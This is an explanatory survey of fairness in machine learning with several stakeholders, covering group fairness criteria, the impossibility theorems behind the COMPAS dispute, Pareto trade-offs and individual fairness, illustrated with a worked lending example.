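# Fairness in machine learning with several objectives and stakeholders: definitions, conflicts and methods

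## What does fairness mean when a learning system serves several parties?

Machine learning systems help decide who gets a loan, which job advertisements a person sees and how a chatbot answers a question. Fairness researchers study how such systems distribute benefits and mistakes among people, and how to build systems that distribute them acceptably. A *stakeholder* is any person, group or organisation whose interests a system's outputs affect. Stakeholders often want different things. A lender wants its money back, an applicant wants the loan, and a regulator wants the lender to obey discrimination law. When a system has several stakeholders, a claim that it is fair means little until we know whose interests the claim covers and how it compares them.

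### The parties

In lending, hiring or bail, a *decision-maker* deploys the system, and *decision subjects* are the people it makes decisions about. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) adds a regulator, modelled as a social planner with a view on how benefits are distributed across groups.

Recommender systems, which choose the songs, hotels or job vacancies to show people, have a different set of stakeholders. *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation* (2017) divides them into consumers, who receive the recommendations, providers, who supply the recommended items, and the platform, which gains from matching them. In *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025) add people who are affected by the system but don't use it, such as a songwriter who earns royalties when a service recommends someone else's recording of their song,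 or children who are given books that a system recommended to their teacher. In their hypothetical music service, the operator can earn more by favouring popular artists, at the expense of lesser-known ones who are trying to build an audience.

Fairness also matters when several hospitals train one model together while each keeps its own patients' records. The model may work well on average but badly for a small hospital with unusual patients. A similar problem arises with chatbots, which companies train partly on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. When those people disagree, a model that gives everyone the same answer cannot satisfy them all.

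Objectives can conflict even when only one party is affected. *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (Jannach, 2022) gives the example of a traveller who wants a hotel that is both cheap and close to the city centre. The traveller has to give up some of one for the other, but makes that choice and lives with the result. The same booking site also serves property owners, who want as many suitable guests as possible to see their rooms, and it earns a higher commission on slightly more expensive hotels. If the site steers the traveller towards a more expensive room, the traveller pays more and others receive the money. The same optimisation methods can be used in both cases, but the justification has to be different, because a gain to the platform does not compensate the traveller.

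*Beyond Personalization* (2019) treats fairness as inherently involving several stakeholders, and argues that the question of fair recommendations does not arise in a system that only matches each user's known preferences. That seems slightly too strong, because such a system may match men's preferences better than women's, in which case the users themselves are stakeholders with grounds for complaint.

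According to *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021), consumers and providers may not care about fairness and may simply want the best outcome for themselves, so fairness is usually a constraint that the system's creators impose because it is part of their mission or because regulators or interest groups demand it. The people who set the constraint may therefore be guessing at what others would want. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes a study of the micro-lending platform Kiva in which researchers interviewed 23 employees about fairness and about how the platform prioritises lenders, borrowers and lending partners, but none of those three groups took part directly.

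### One set of loans, counted several ways

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B. Of these applicants, 500 in A and 200 in B would repay a loan. These shares, 50% and 20%, are the groups' *base rates*. The lender cannot see who would repay, so it approves those it predicts will repay, 500 in A and 200 in B. Counting the right and wrong decisions of each kind gives a confusion matrix for each group.

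| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay (true positives) | 400 | 160 |
| Approved, would default (false positives) | 100 | 40 |
| Refused, would have repaid (false negatives) | 100 | 40 |
| Refused, would have defaulted (true negatives) | 400 | 760 |
| Selection rate: approved, out of all applicants | 50% | 20% |
| True positive rate: approved, out of those who would repay | 80% | 80% |
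| False positive rate: approved, out of those who would default | 20% | 5% |
| Precision: would repay, out of those approved | 80% | 80% |
| False omission rate: would have repaid, out of those refused | 20% | 5% |

Whether the lender treated the groups alike depends on which row is compared. Each common group criterion requires the groups to have equal values in some of these rows. In the definitions below, D is the decision (1 for approval), Y is the true outcome (1 for repayment) and G is the group.

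**Independence**, also called demographic parity, requires decisions to have the same distribution in every group, so P(D = 1 | G) must be equal for A and B. The lender fails this test because it approves 50% of group A and only 20% of group B, which is group B's complaint. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, describe circumstances that strengthen the case for independence. One is that approval is good for a person whatever the outcome. This fits college admission better than lending, since a loan that someone cannot repay may damage their credit score. Another is that the recorded outcome is suspect. For instance, some measures of past repayment cover only formal banks, and so understate the record of immigrant communities that lent to each other informally. The weakness of independence is that it does not depend on how well applicants are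 chosen. Patty and Penn (2022) point out in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* that a rule that ignores all data about the applicants, such as a lottery, can satisfy it.

**Separation**, or equalized odds, requires people with the same true outcome to have the same chance of a positive decision in every group. In lending, P(D = 1 | Y, G) must be equal across groups both for applicants who would repay and for those who would default. An applicant who wants to be judged by what she would have done can object if she would have repaid but would have had a better chance of a loan in the other group. Creditworthy applicants in B do not have that complaint here, because the true positive rate is 80% in both groups. Researchers call this half of separation, equal true positive rates, *equal opportunity*. The other half fails, since people who would default get a loan 20% of the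 time in A and 5% of the time in B. In lending, it is unclear which group that favours. In bail decisions, where a positive prediction can mean detention, the false positive rate is the risk that a court detains someone who would not have reoffended, so a difference between groups is serious.

**Sufficiency** requires people who receive the same decision to have the same chance of the outcome Y = 1, whatever their group, so P(Y = 1 | D, G) must be equal for A and B both among the approved and among the refused. This criterion is closest to the decision-maker's own concern. Patty and Penn contrast the qualified applicant, who may care most about the true positive rate, with the firm, which may care most about precision. Mitchell and colleagues likewise assign sufficiency to the viewpoint of the decision-maker, who knows the prediction but not the outcome when deciding. If approved borrowers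 in B repaid less often than those in A, approval would be a less reliable sign of repayment in B, and the lender could fairly object. Precision is 80% in both groups, so the lender has no such objection. But 20% of refused applicants in A would have repaid, compared with only 5% in B, so sufficiency fails.

So the lender fully meets none of the three criteria, but meets half of each of two. The lender could advertise the 80% rows and a campaigner could publicise the 50% and 20% figures, and both would be telling the truth.

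The lender also has an advantage in this argument because it can calculate precision from its own records, which show who repaid among the people it approved. Nobody observes whether the refused applicants would have repaid, a problem that Mitchell and colleagues discuss as selective labels. The true positive rate, which creditworthy applicants care about most, therefore has to be estimated.

Many systems produce a score first and a decision afterwards, and all three criteria apply to scores as well. A score is also *calibrated* if, among people who receive the score s, a fraction s have the outcome. Suppose that the lender gives every approved applicant a score of 0.8, every refused applicant in A 0.2 and every refused applicant in B 0.05. These scores are calibrated within each group, which implies sufficiency, since a score of 0.8 then means an 80% chance of repayment in either group.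 But if the lender approves everyone who scores above 0.5, its decisions violate sufficiency, because refused applicants have a 20% chance of repaying in A and a 5% chance in B. An applicant may therefore learn little about a system's decisions from knowing that its scores are calibrated.

Each criterion can also be met in a degenerate case. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) note in *The Pokémon Theorem* that a constant score satisfies independence and that a perfect score satisfies both separation and sufficiency. The issue behind the 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use for defendants, is whether an ordinary, imperfect score can meet several of the criteria together.

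### An older argument about tests

These definitions predate the field that now uses them. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces them to the years after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, when the public began to ask whether tests for college places and jobs discriminated on grounds that the Act forbade. T. Anne Cleary proposed that a test is biased against a group if the common prediction line is consistently too high or too low for its members. Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that one should judge how a test is used, not just the test itself. He proposed that the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed should be the same in each group. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates, and Robert Linn described equal precision without advocating it. In 1976 Petersen and Novick considered the full pairs of conditions that researchers now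 call separation and sufficiency.

The lender in the example satisfies Thorndike's measure, because it approves 500 applicants in the group where 500 would repay and 200 in the group where 200 would. It also satisfies Cole's and Linn's measures, but fails both of Petersen and Novick's. The testing researchers also found that some of their criteria conflicted. They could not agree which should take priority, and had largely dropped the subject by the end of the 1970s. Several concluded that the choice could not be made statistically. "Values are implicit in the models", Linn wrote in 1976, and he wanted people to deal with them explicitly.

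### Utilities and the Pareto frontier

All the rates above count decisions, but they leave out how much a decision matters to each person and how much the lender profits. Assigning each party a *utility*, a number for how good an outcome is for that party, accounts for both. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) gives decision subjects one value for each of the four combinations of decision and outcome. The rates above are then special cases. For example, selection rate is average utility when approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0 for both repayers and defaulters.

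Suppose the lender earns 10 on each repaid loan and loses 30 on each default. A borrower gains 10 from a loan she repays and loses 5 if she defaults. A refusal is worth 0 to both. The lender has three options. *Keep* leaves its decisions as they are. *Cut* equalises selection rates at 20% by refusing 300 of the 500 approved applicants in A, chosen by lot. *Add* equalises them at 50% by approving another 300 applicants in B, drawn by lot from those the lender had refused. Since 5% of that pool would repay, about 15 of the 300 repay and 285 default.

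| Option | Approved in A and B | Lender's total | Average applicant in A | Average applicant in B | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 500 and 200 | 1,400 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Cut | 200 and 200 | 800 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Add | 500 and 500 | −7,000 | 3.5 | 0.125 | 3.375 |

One option *Pareto-dominates* another if it is better on at least one objective and at least as good on all the others. An option is *Pareto-optimal* if no available alternative dominates it, and the *Pareto frontier* is the set of results of all the Pareto-optimal options. Here the two objectives are a high total for the lender and a small gap between the groups. Keep dominates Add because it is better on both. Neither Keep nor Cut dominates the other, since the lender does better under Keep and the gap is smaller under Cut. Both are Pareto-optimal, and the frontier consists of two points, a total of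 1,400 with a gap of 2.1 and a total of 800 with no gap. Policies that approve between 200 and 500 loans in A would fill in the line between them. Along that line, every 100 loans that the lender withholds from A lowers its total by 200 and narrows the gap by 0.7.

The frontier depends on which objectives are included. If the two groups' utilities replace the gap between them as objectives, Keep dominates Cut, because the lender and the applicants in A gain and those in B lose nothing. Cut closes the gap only by making group A worse off, which philosophers call levelling down. Gupta and colleagues consider a social planner who penalises differences between groups, for whom Cut stays on the frontier, and one who looks only at the worst-off group, for whom Keep dominates Cut.

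Add gives group B the equal selection rate that independence requires, but it leaves the average applicant in B with less than a tenth of what she had. Much of this loss comes from a simplification in the example, where the lender cannot tell which of the refused applicants are better risks. A lender with more detailed information could extend credit in B at far lower cost and would have different options to choose from.

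### Three families of definitions

Most formal definitions of fairness among several parties belong to one of three families, and they rank the three options differently.

The oldest family of definitions requires **equality between groups**. It includes independence, separation and sufficiency, as well as equality of average utility, which only Cut achieves. For marketplaces, *Facets of Fairness in Search and Recommendation* (2020) counts a recommendation as fair to providers if all of them have an equal chance of exposure to consumers. Equality is easy to state and audit, but it is satisfied whether the parties do equally well or equally badly.

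A **welfare function** turns the utilities of several parties into one number for the system to maximise. The simplest is the sum. Max-min fairness, after the philosopher John Rawls, takes the utility of the worst-off party, and prioritarian functions give extra weight to those who are worse off. Applied to the two groups of applicants, max-min scores Keep and Cut both at 1.4 and ranks Add last. Any welfare function that rises whenever somebody gains and nobody loses will rank Keep above Cut. The inputs are hard to set because someone has to decide that a default lowers a borrower's utility by 5 rather than 50, and that her utility is comparable with the lender's.

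**Guaranteed minimums** require every party to reach some floor but don't restrict outcomes above it. Philosophers call the corresponding view sufficientarianism. Platforms have commercial reasons to adopt such rules. Jannach mentions that job sites may have to give each paid advertisement a minimum number of relevant views, and that booking sites may need to show every listed hotel often enough to keep its owner from leaving. New sellers are the most likely to need this protection. *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) explains that common recommendation algorithms favour what is already popular, which can make it harder for newcomers to do well.

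In the lending example, a floor of 1 for the average applicant in each group rules out Add but permits Keep and Cut, and the lender would choose Keep. With a floor of 2, none of the three options qualifies, so the lender would have to predict more accurately who in group B will repay, or persuade whoever set the floor to lower it.

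## Can the common group criteria all be met at once?

The lender in the previous section met half of separation and half of sufficiency. It could not have met both in full, because no system with imperfect predictions can do so when its groups have different base rates. Researchers worked this out after the dispute over the COMPAS risk score.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS scores defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. As Matsui Smola and Smola recount, the news organisation ProPublica found in 2016 that the system had labelled Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the score was calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate.

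ProPublica complained that COMPAS scores violated separation, and Northpointe replied that they satisfied sufficiency. ProPublica's figure matters most to a defendant who would not have reoffended, and Northpointe's to a judge who needs to know what a score means. Neither finding refutes the other. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that no score can meet both criteria when the groups reoffend at different rates, apart from some degenerate cases. In the COMPAS data that Matsui Smola and Smola analyse, those rates differ by 13 percentage points.

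### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova's result follows from counting. Take a group of n people in which a share p has the outcome. A rule with true positive rate TPR produces TPR × p × n true positives. Write PPV, for positive predictive value, for the rule's precision. Each true positive then comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Dividing the false positives by the (1 − p) × n people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

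FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The lending table satisfies this identity. In group A, where half the applicants would repay, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. In group B, where a fifth would repay, it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. Because precision and true positive rates were equal across the groups, the false positive rates had to differ by a factor of four, the ratio between the two groups' odds of repayment.

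Suppose the lender now wants equal false positive rates too. If it keeps both true positive rates at 80% and lets the false positive rate in B rise to 20%, it approves 160 repayers and 160 defaulters in B, so precision there falls to 50%. If it instead keeps precision at 80% and cuts the false positive rate in A to 5%, it can approve only 100 of the 500 people in A who would repay.

When base rates differ, the identity allows precision and both error rates to match across groups only if the rule has no true positives, which makes it useless, or no false positives. A rule with no false positives can still be far from perfect. If the lender approved half of the repayers in each group and no defaulters, all three measures would match. Sufficiency would still fail, because a third of the refused applicants in A would have repaid, compared with a ninth in B.

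### Why each pair of criteria conflicts

Any two of independence, separation and sufficiency conflict when base rates differ between groups. The proofs use only averages. Let p be the base rate in group A and q the base rate in group B.

**Independence and separation.** The selection rate in A is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, which equals FPR + p × (TPR − FPR). Separation makes TPR and FPR the same in both groups, so the selection rates differ by (p − q) × (TPR − FPR). Independence requires this difference to be zero. Since p and q differ, TPR must equal FPR. People who would repay are then no more likely to get a loan than people who would default. For a score, the same argument applies to the rule "approve above t" at every threshold t, so only a score that carries no information about the outcome, such as a constant or a lottery number, can satisfy both criteria.

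**Independence and sufficiency.** These two criteria cannot both hold when the groups' base rates differ. Under sufficiency, the share of people with the outcome at score s is some number f(s) that is the same for both groups. A group's base rate is the average of f(s) over its members' scores. Independence gives both groups the same distribution of scores, so their base rates would have to be equal. Even a perfect score is not an exception, because it fails independence when base rates differ.

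**Separation and sufficiency.** Replacing each score s by f(s) makes it calibrated within each group and preserves separation. Let m₁ be the average score among people with the outcome and m₀ the average among people without it. By separation, both averages are the same in the two groups. By calibration, each group's average score equals its base rate, so p = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀, and likewise for q. Subtracting the equations gives p − q = (p − q) × (m₁ − m₀), so m₁ − m₀ = 1 when p and q differ. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, both criteria can then hold only if the score is perfect, with everyone who has the outcome scoring 1 and everyone else scoring 0.

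This last argument is the theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan. The proof assumes only calibration within groups and equal average scores across groups within each outcome class. The second condition is weaker than full separation. Matsui Smola and Smola credit the other two conflicts to a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan.

Some combinations of narrower measures can be met at once. Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *Maximal Fairness*, took six common measures, including demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal overall accuracy, and looked for every set that can be met at once but to which none of the other measures can be added. They found twelve such sets, seven with two measures and five with three. An organisation can therefore meet four of the six only in special cases.

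### Longer lists of criteria

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of criteria can settle whether a system is fair if the two groups' data differ. They call this the Pokémon theorem, after the game in which players try to catch every creature.

Their argument is geometric. Many criteria compare an average between groups. Independence, for instance, compares the average of a quantity that is 1 for approved applicants and 0 for the rest. They represent each person's data as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, average the arrows within each group, and subtract one average from the other to get an arrow that represents how the groups differ. Each of these criteria corresponds to a direction in the same space, and it holds when the difference arrow is at right angles to that direction.

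If every criterion on a list holds, the difference arrow is at right angles to all of them, but it still has some length because the groups differ. Its direction is therefore another criterion, and that one fails. Similarly, a vertical pole has no extent north, east or in any direction between them, but it does have height. If a designer changes the system so that the failed criterion also holds, the theorem applies again to the longer list.

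Unlike the pairwise conflicts, this result holds even when base rates are equal, but it requires data that can take infinitely many values. With only d possible values, d − 1 suitable criteria are enough to show that the groups have the same distribution.

The theorem's standard is very demanding because it counts any difference between the groups' data as a violation. For example, applicants in A may be older than those in B even if the lender has wronged no one. Matsui Smola and Smola accept that whether a detected difference matters depends on the application. So the theorem is a good reason to distrust a vendor who offers a completed checklist as proof of fairness, but it is not evidence that a particular system is unfair.

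A longer list of criteria does reduce the difference between groups that can go undetected. The m criteria that minimize this difference in the worst case are the m directions along which the pooled data vary most. If λ is the variance along the next direction, the largest difference that can remain undetected is R × λʳ, where R and r are constants that limit how much of the groups' difference can lie in directions of low variance. When the variances fall as a power of m, the largest undetected difference does too, but in general it never reaches zero.

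On real data, the difference between groups can shrink quickly as criteria are added. Matsui Smola and Smola measured how many criteria it took to leave 10% of the squared difference. They needed 2 for Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data, 12 for men and women in the Adult census income dataset, and 30 for white and non-white respondents in Californian census data. A single criterion built from the observed difference between the groups did better than any of these sets of criteria and left only noise. An auditor should therefore look at how the groups actually differ before choosing what to test.

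### How close can a system get?

The theorems above concern exact equality, but few people would object if two groups' error rates differed by a tenth of a percentage point. How much the theorems matter in practice therefore depends on how large the unavoidable differences are.

Matsui Smola and Smola give a lower limit on the total violation of separation and calibration. The total is at least the difference in base rates between the groups multiplied by the score's mean error, which is its average distance from the true outcome (0 or 1). The total has two parts: the difference between the groups in how far their average scores miss their base rates, and a weighted average of the between-group gaps in average score among people with the outcome and among people without it. For example, if the base rates differ by 0.3 and the mean error is 0.3, the total violation is at least 0.09.

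With the lender's calibrated scores of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.05, the mean error in A is 0.32 and the base-rate gap is 0.3, so the violations must total at least 0.3 × 0.32 = 0.096. People who would repay have nearly equal average scores, 0.68 in A and 0.65 in B, but people who would default average 0.32 in A and about 0.09 in B. Weighting these two gaps by the shares of repayers and defaulters in B gives a total of 0.19, twice the minimum. With a base-rate gap of 0.13, as in the COMPAS data, and a mean error of 0.3, the minimum would be only 0.04.

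More accurate predictions do not reduce the conflict between independence and calibration. The difference between the groups' average scores, plus any difference in their calibration error, must be at least as large as the difference between their base rates. If a lender's two groups have base rates of 50% and 20%, its violations of the two criteria must total at least 0.3.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and precision that are possible for two groups when each measure may differ between them by up to a set tolerance. They used only whole percentage values and counted only combinations that satisfy Chouldechova's identity. The table gives their counts for two groups that both have a base rate of 20%, for the lender's base rates, and for all the pairs of base rates they tried.

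| Largest allowed difference | Base rates 20% and 20% | Base rates 20% and 50% | All pairs of base rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350 | 0 | 3,640 |
| 2 percentage points | 788 | 11 | 9,964 |
| 5 percentage points | 2,064 | 169 | 36,796 |
| 10 percentage points | 5,440 | 1,353 | 199,314 |

The absolute numbers depend on the grid, so only the comparisons are meaningful. A tolerance of 5 points makes an otherwise impossible task possible for the lender, but leaves about a twelfth as many combinations as there are when both base rates are 20%. Many of the lender's 169 combinations are also useless. In at least 60, precision is below 50% in both groups, so the lender would do better in A by approving people at random. In 58, precision is at least 75% in both groups.

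Chouldechova's identity explains why the good combinations are possible. With equal precision and equal true positive rates, the lender's false positive rate in A must be four times the rate in B. If the lender can predict well enough to get these rates down to 6% and 1.5%, they differ by only 4.5 percentage points, which is within the tolerance. But a defaulter in A is still four times as likely to get a loan as a defaulter in B. ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS was about a ratio of this kind, so a tolerance on differences would not necessarily have resolved it.

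Bell and colleagues also considered accuracy in place of precision, and found that many more combinations of error rates were feasible. For a base-rate gap of 30 points and a tolerance of 5 points, their formula implies that 56% of all combinations of the two error rates are feasible. This is to be expected, because equal accuracy hardly conflicts with separation. For example, a rule with false positive and false negative rates of 20% in both groups is 80% accurate in both, whatever the base rates.

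They then tested five real datasets, with 16 prediction tasks and 32 pairings of a task with an attribute such as sex or race. For each pairing, an optimiser searched for a set of k people to select that would nearly equalise both error rates and precision, with 30% of the selections wrong. It found a suitable set for at least one value of k in all but 3 of the 32 pairings. Base rates near 50% helped. In a task about travel time to work, racial groups' base rates differed by up to 21 points, and selections of 5% to 55% of people were feasible. In a German test taken by Ukrainian school leavers, the rural and urban base rates were 27% and 9%, and no selection of any size was feasible.

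The optimiser in this experiment was given everyone's true outcome, so the result shows only that a suitable set of people exists. A lender would still have to identify them from their application forms. Bell and colleagues list finding models that can do this as an open problem. Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022) had already made some progress in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, with a method that adjusts an existing model's outputs to come as close as possible to meeting demographic parity, equalized odds and equal precision at once. In their experiments, it improved all three with little loss of performance.

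Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, draw on this work to argue that developers should keep conflicting metrics and agree on acceptable tolerances. (They describe the Bell study as covering 18 datasets, but it covers five.) Their main reason is that each metric reflects some group's idea of fairness, so dropping one to restore consistency also drops that group's view. That seems right for measurement, since reporting another rate takes little effort. But a lender that cannot keep every rate within its tolerance still needs a way to choose which one to sacrifice, and their argument does not provide one.

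### Decisions that satisfy sufficiency

A decision-maker who gives up on separation and settles for sufficiency generally cannot achieve it by applying one threshold to calibrated scores. The scores themselves satisfy sufficiency, but the resulting decisions may not, as the lender's refusals showed. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, work out the best decisions that satisfy sufficiency.

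One way to find the most accurate rule that satisfies sufficiency starts by mapping every pair of precision and false omission rate attainable in each group. The base rate constrains these pairs because it equals the share approved times precision plus the share refused times the false omission rate. Approving the highest scores first gives the most extreme pairs. Mixing such a threshold with a lottery that approves the same share of people moves both numbers towards the base rate. A rule satisfies sufficiency if it gives both groups the same pair, so the candidates lie where the two groups' regions of attainable pairs overlap. The most accurate rule lies on the edge of that overlap, which is usually the edge of only one group's region. That group's decisions then follow a threshold, while the other group's are partly random.

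For the lender in the running example, the regions do not overlap. No score in A is below 0.2, so at least 20% of the refused applicants there would have repaid. The refused applicants in B would need to match that rate, but 20% is the average for all of B, so there would be nobody better than average left to approve. The lender could formally comply by refusing everyone in B, since refused applicants would then repay at a rate of 20% in both groups and B would have no approved applicants to compare.

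The method works on real scores, which are finer. On FICO credit scores, the most accurate unconstrained rule has an accuracy of 88.2%. Its precision is 91% for white people and 79% for Black people, and its false omission rate is 20% for white people and 13% for Black people. The most accurate rule that satisfies sufficiency has a precision of 91% and a false omission rate of 23% for both groups, and its accuracy is 86.8%. On Californian income data, with men and women as the groups, requiring sufficiency lowered accuracy only from 81.9% to 81.7%.

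The rule loses little accuracy on FICO scores, but the formula that links the base rate to the two measures implies that the share of Black people classed as creditworthy falls by roughly 15 percentage points. Sufficiency protects the lender's confidence in its approvals, but here it disadvantages Black applicants. The rule is partly random for white applicants, so two people with the same score can get different decisions, which raises a question of fairness between individuals.

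Benger and Ligett also compute the sufficient rule that comes closest to separation, and find that it is often about as accurate as the most accurate sufficient rule. With more groups, all the regions have to overlap at once, so exact sufficiency may become impossible.

### When people respond to the rule

All of these results treat the base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) lets them depend on the decision rule. In its model, each person decides whether to comply with a requirement, such as paying tax correctly, and complying has a private cost. A favourable decision is worth r (the "stakes"). Complying raises the chance of a favourable decision from FPR to TPR, so a person complies if the cost is at most r × (TPR − FPR). A group's base rate is the share of its members whose cost is that low.

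An institution can then satisfy both separation and equal precision in two steps. It first equalises the true and false positive rates across groups, adding randomness to the decisions where necessary. It then changes the stakes for each group until both groups comply at the same rate, which makes the base rates equal and removes the conflict. Penn and Patty prove that this is always possible under mild conditions, without discouraging anyone from complying.

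The drawback is that the same decision may have different consequences for different groups. Suppose compliance costs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and average 0 in group X and 1 in group Y. Suppose also that the true and false positive rates are 80% and 20%. If a favourable decision is worth 1 to everybody, 73% of X and 34% of Y comply, and precision is 91% in X and 68% in Y. To raise compliance in Y to 73%, the institution has to make a favourable decision worth 2.67 to members of Y while it stays worth 1 to members of X.

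Unequal stakes are unavoidable when compliance is harder throughout one group in this way. They are unnecessary if the groups' cost distributions cross, meaning that the same share of each group has costs below some positive amount, because the institution can then set common stakes that bring both groups to that point. Societies sometimes accept unequal consequences, as with means-tested benefits and fines that scale with income, but an institution would have to defend unequal stakes openly.

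The model applies to behaviour that people can still choose, such as tax compliance. Penn and Patty exclude past criminal history and medical diagnoses, which no incentive can change. Applying the model to COMPAS would mean changing the consequences of a score to alter how often defendants reoffend in future, which is a much larger undertaking than adjusting the score.

### Conflict within a single criterion

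The conflicts so far have been between criteria. Than (2026) argues in *No-Free-Fairness* that even a single criterion can be impossible to meet at an acceptable level of harm or error. The criterion is the ratio of average harm or error outside a group to the average inside it, using any non-negative measure. A ratio of 1 means parity.

Than assumes that some group has an irreducible cost: even the best possible rule makes mistakes on it. Parity then raises the average cost for the whole population to at least that level. Suppose a fifth of patients have a condition that doctors cannot diagnose with less than 10% error, while 2% is achievable for everyone else. The best overall error rate is 3.6%, but requiring equal error rates raises it to 10%, because the only way to reach parity is to diagnose the other patients worse. Unlike the older theorems, this result applies to ranking and regression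 as well as to yes-or-no decisions.

Than's summary that every rule is "either bad or unfair" is too strong. If both groups are equally hard to predict, the best rule already achieves parity. The theorem creates a conflict only when one group is harder to predict than the other.

According to another of Than's theorems, when a perfect rule exists but data is limited, any learning method has an expected ratio of at least 1/4 in some cases. Parity is a ratio of 1, so this bound does not rule it out. Than also concludes that strict fairness can require exponentially more data. But the inequality behind that claim bounds the error of every learning method, including those that ignore fairness, so it does not show that fairness is what requires the extra data.

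The remaining theorem is more useful in practice. It shows that the same trade-off holds for the best rule that a given type of model can represent, not only for the best possible rule. A lender whose model uses only formal bank records may predict poorly for immigrants who borrowed from each other informally, however many of those records it collects. Adding data about informal loans could lower the minimum error for that group, and so reduce the accuracy lost by requiring parity.

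## Does fairness to large groups conflict with fairness to individuals and subgroups?

The group criteria compare averages over large groups such as A and B. A lender can meet them while making opposite decisions about two nearly identical applicants, or while refusing everyone in a smaller group that nobody checked. Researchers have tried to address these problems by comparing individuals with each other and by checking many more groups.

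### Similar people, similar chances

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed that a system should treat similar people similarly, a requirement now known as *individual fairness*. It needs a distance d(x, y) between any two people, which is 0 if they are alike for the task at hand and close to 1 if they are very different. For a yes-or-no decision, the requirement is then:

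|P(approve x) − P(approve y)| ≤ d(x, y)

If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of a loan may differ by at most 10 percentage points. The condition applies to every pair of people, so 2,000 applicants generate 1,999,000 constraints. The lender can always satisfy them all by giving everyone the same chance. It can use linear programming to find the rule that suits it best among those that satisfy every constraint.

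Dwork and colleagues want the distance to be public and open to revision, and expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it. One of their examples is an advertising network that sorts website visitors into 66 categories. A bank uses these categories to decide which credit card to show each visitor. The bank would say which card it prefers to show to which visitors, and the network would enforce the distance.

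For the lender in the running example, an obvious distance between two applicants is the difference in their chances of repaying. The lender's rule then fails, because applicants in A with scores of 0.8 and 0.2 are 0.6 apart but their chances of a loan differ by 1. Any sharp cut-off fails in the same way for applicants just either side of it. Approving each applicant with a probability equal to their score would pass, and would approve 50% of A and 20% of B.

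Individual fairness therefore does not always ensure independence. Dwork and colleagues prove that it does only when the groups are close together under the chosen distance. They measure this closeness by the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move to reproduce the other group's distribution. For the lender's scores this distance is 0.3, equal to the gap between 50% and 20%.

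### Two thresholds

Now suppose that repayment chances are spread evenly between 0.2 and 1 in group A and between 0 and 0.8 in group B. A common threshold of 0.5 approves 62.5% of A and 37.5% of B. To equalise these rates, the lender sets a threshold of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, which approves half of each group. If one applicant from each group has a repayment chance of 0.5, the lender refuses the one from A and approves the one from B, although the distance between them is 0. The same happens to the quarter of each group whose chance lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

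More lotteries would not remove the problem. If the lender considers only repayment chances and never favours a worse risk over a better one, it can equalise the approval rates here only by giving everyone the same chance of approval. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that if a model's predictions are distributed differently in two groups, the smallest adjustment that makes them independent of group must assign different outputs to some identical predictions.

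*On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) uses a weaker condition, which lets the rule depend on group membership and requires it to vary smoothly only within each group. The lender may then treat equal risks differently across groups, so the refused applicant in A, who is comparing himself with someone in B, has no grounds for complaint under this condition.

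### Is the conflict only apparent?

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the real disagreement is about why groups differ. People can be judged similar only after someone decides which differences matter. For example, *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) points out that a young, obese person and an old, fit one may have a similar risk of stroke.

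Binns imagines a college admissions panel which concludes that adversity lowers the scores of applicants from one group by an average of 100 points on the SAT, a US admissions test. The panel can then treat a score of 1500 from that group as similar to 1600 from the other. Dwork and colleagues had already allowed for such adjustments. According to Binns, each view of what causes the differences between groups can be matched by a measure of individual fairness or by one of group fairness.

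| Assumed cause of the gap | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Unadjusted distance | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Distance adjusted for group | Independence |

The measures conflict when they come from different rows. This also happens between two group measures, as in the COMPAS dispute.

If the lender attributes the whole difference of 0.2 between A and B to injustice, a chance of 0.5 in B corresponds to 0.7 in A. The thresholds of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B are then equivalent, and the two applicants with a chance of 0.5 no longer count as similar.

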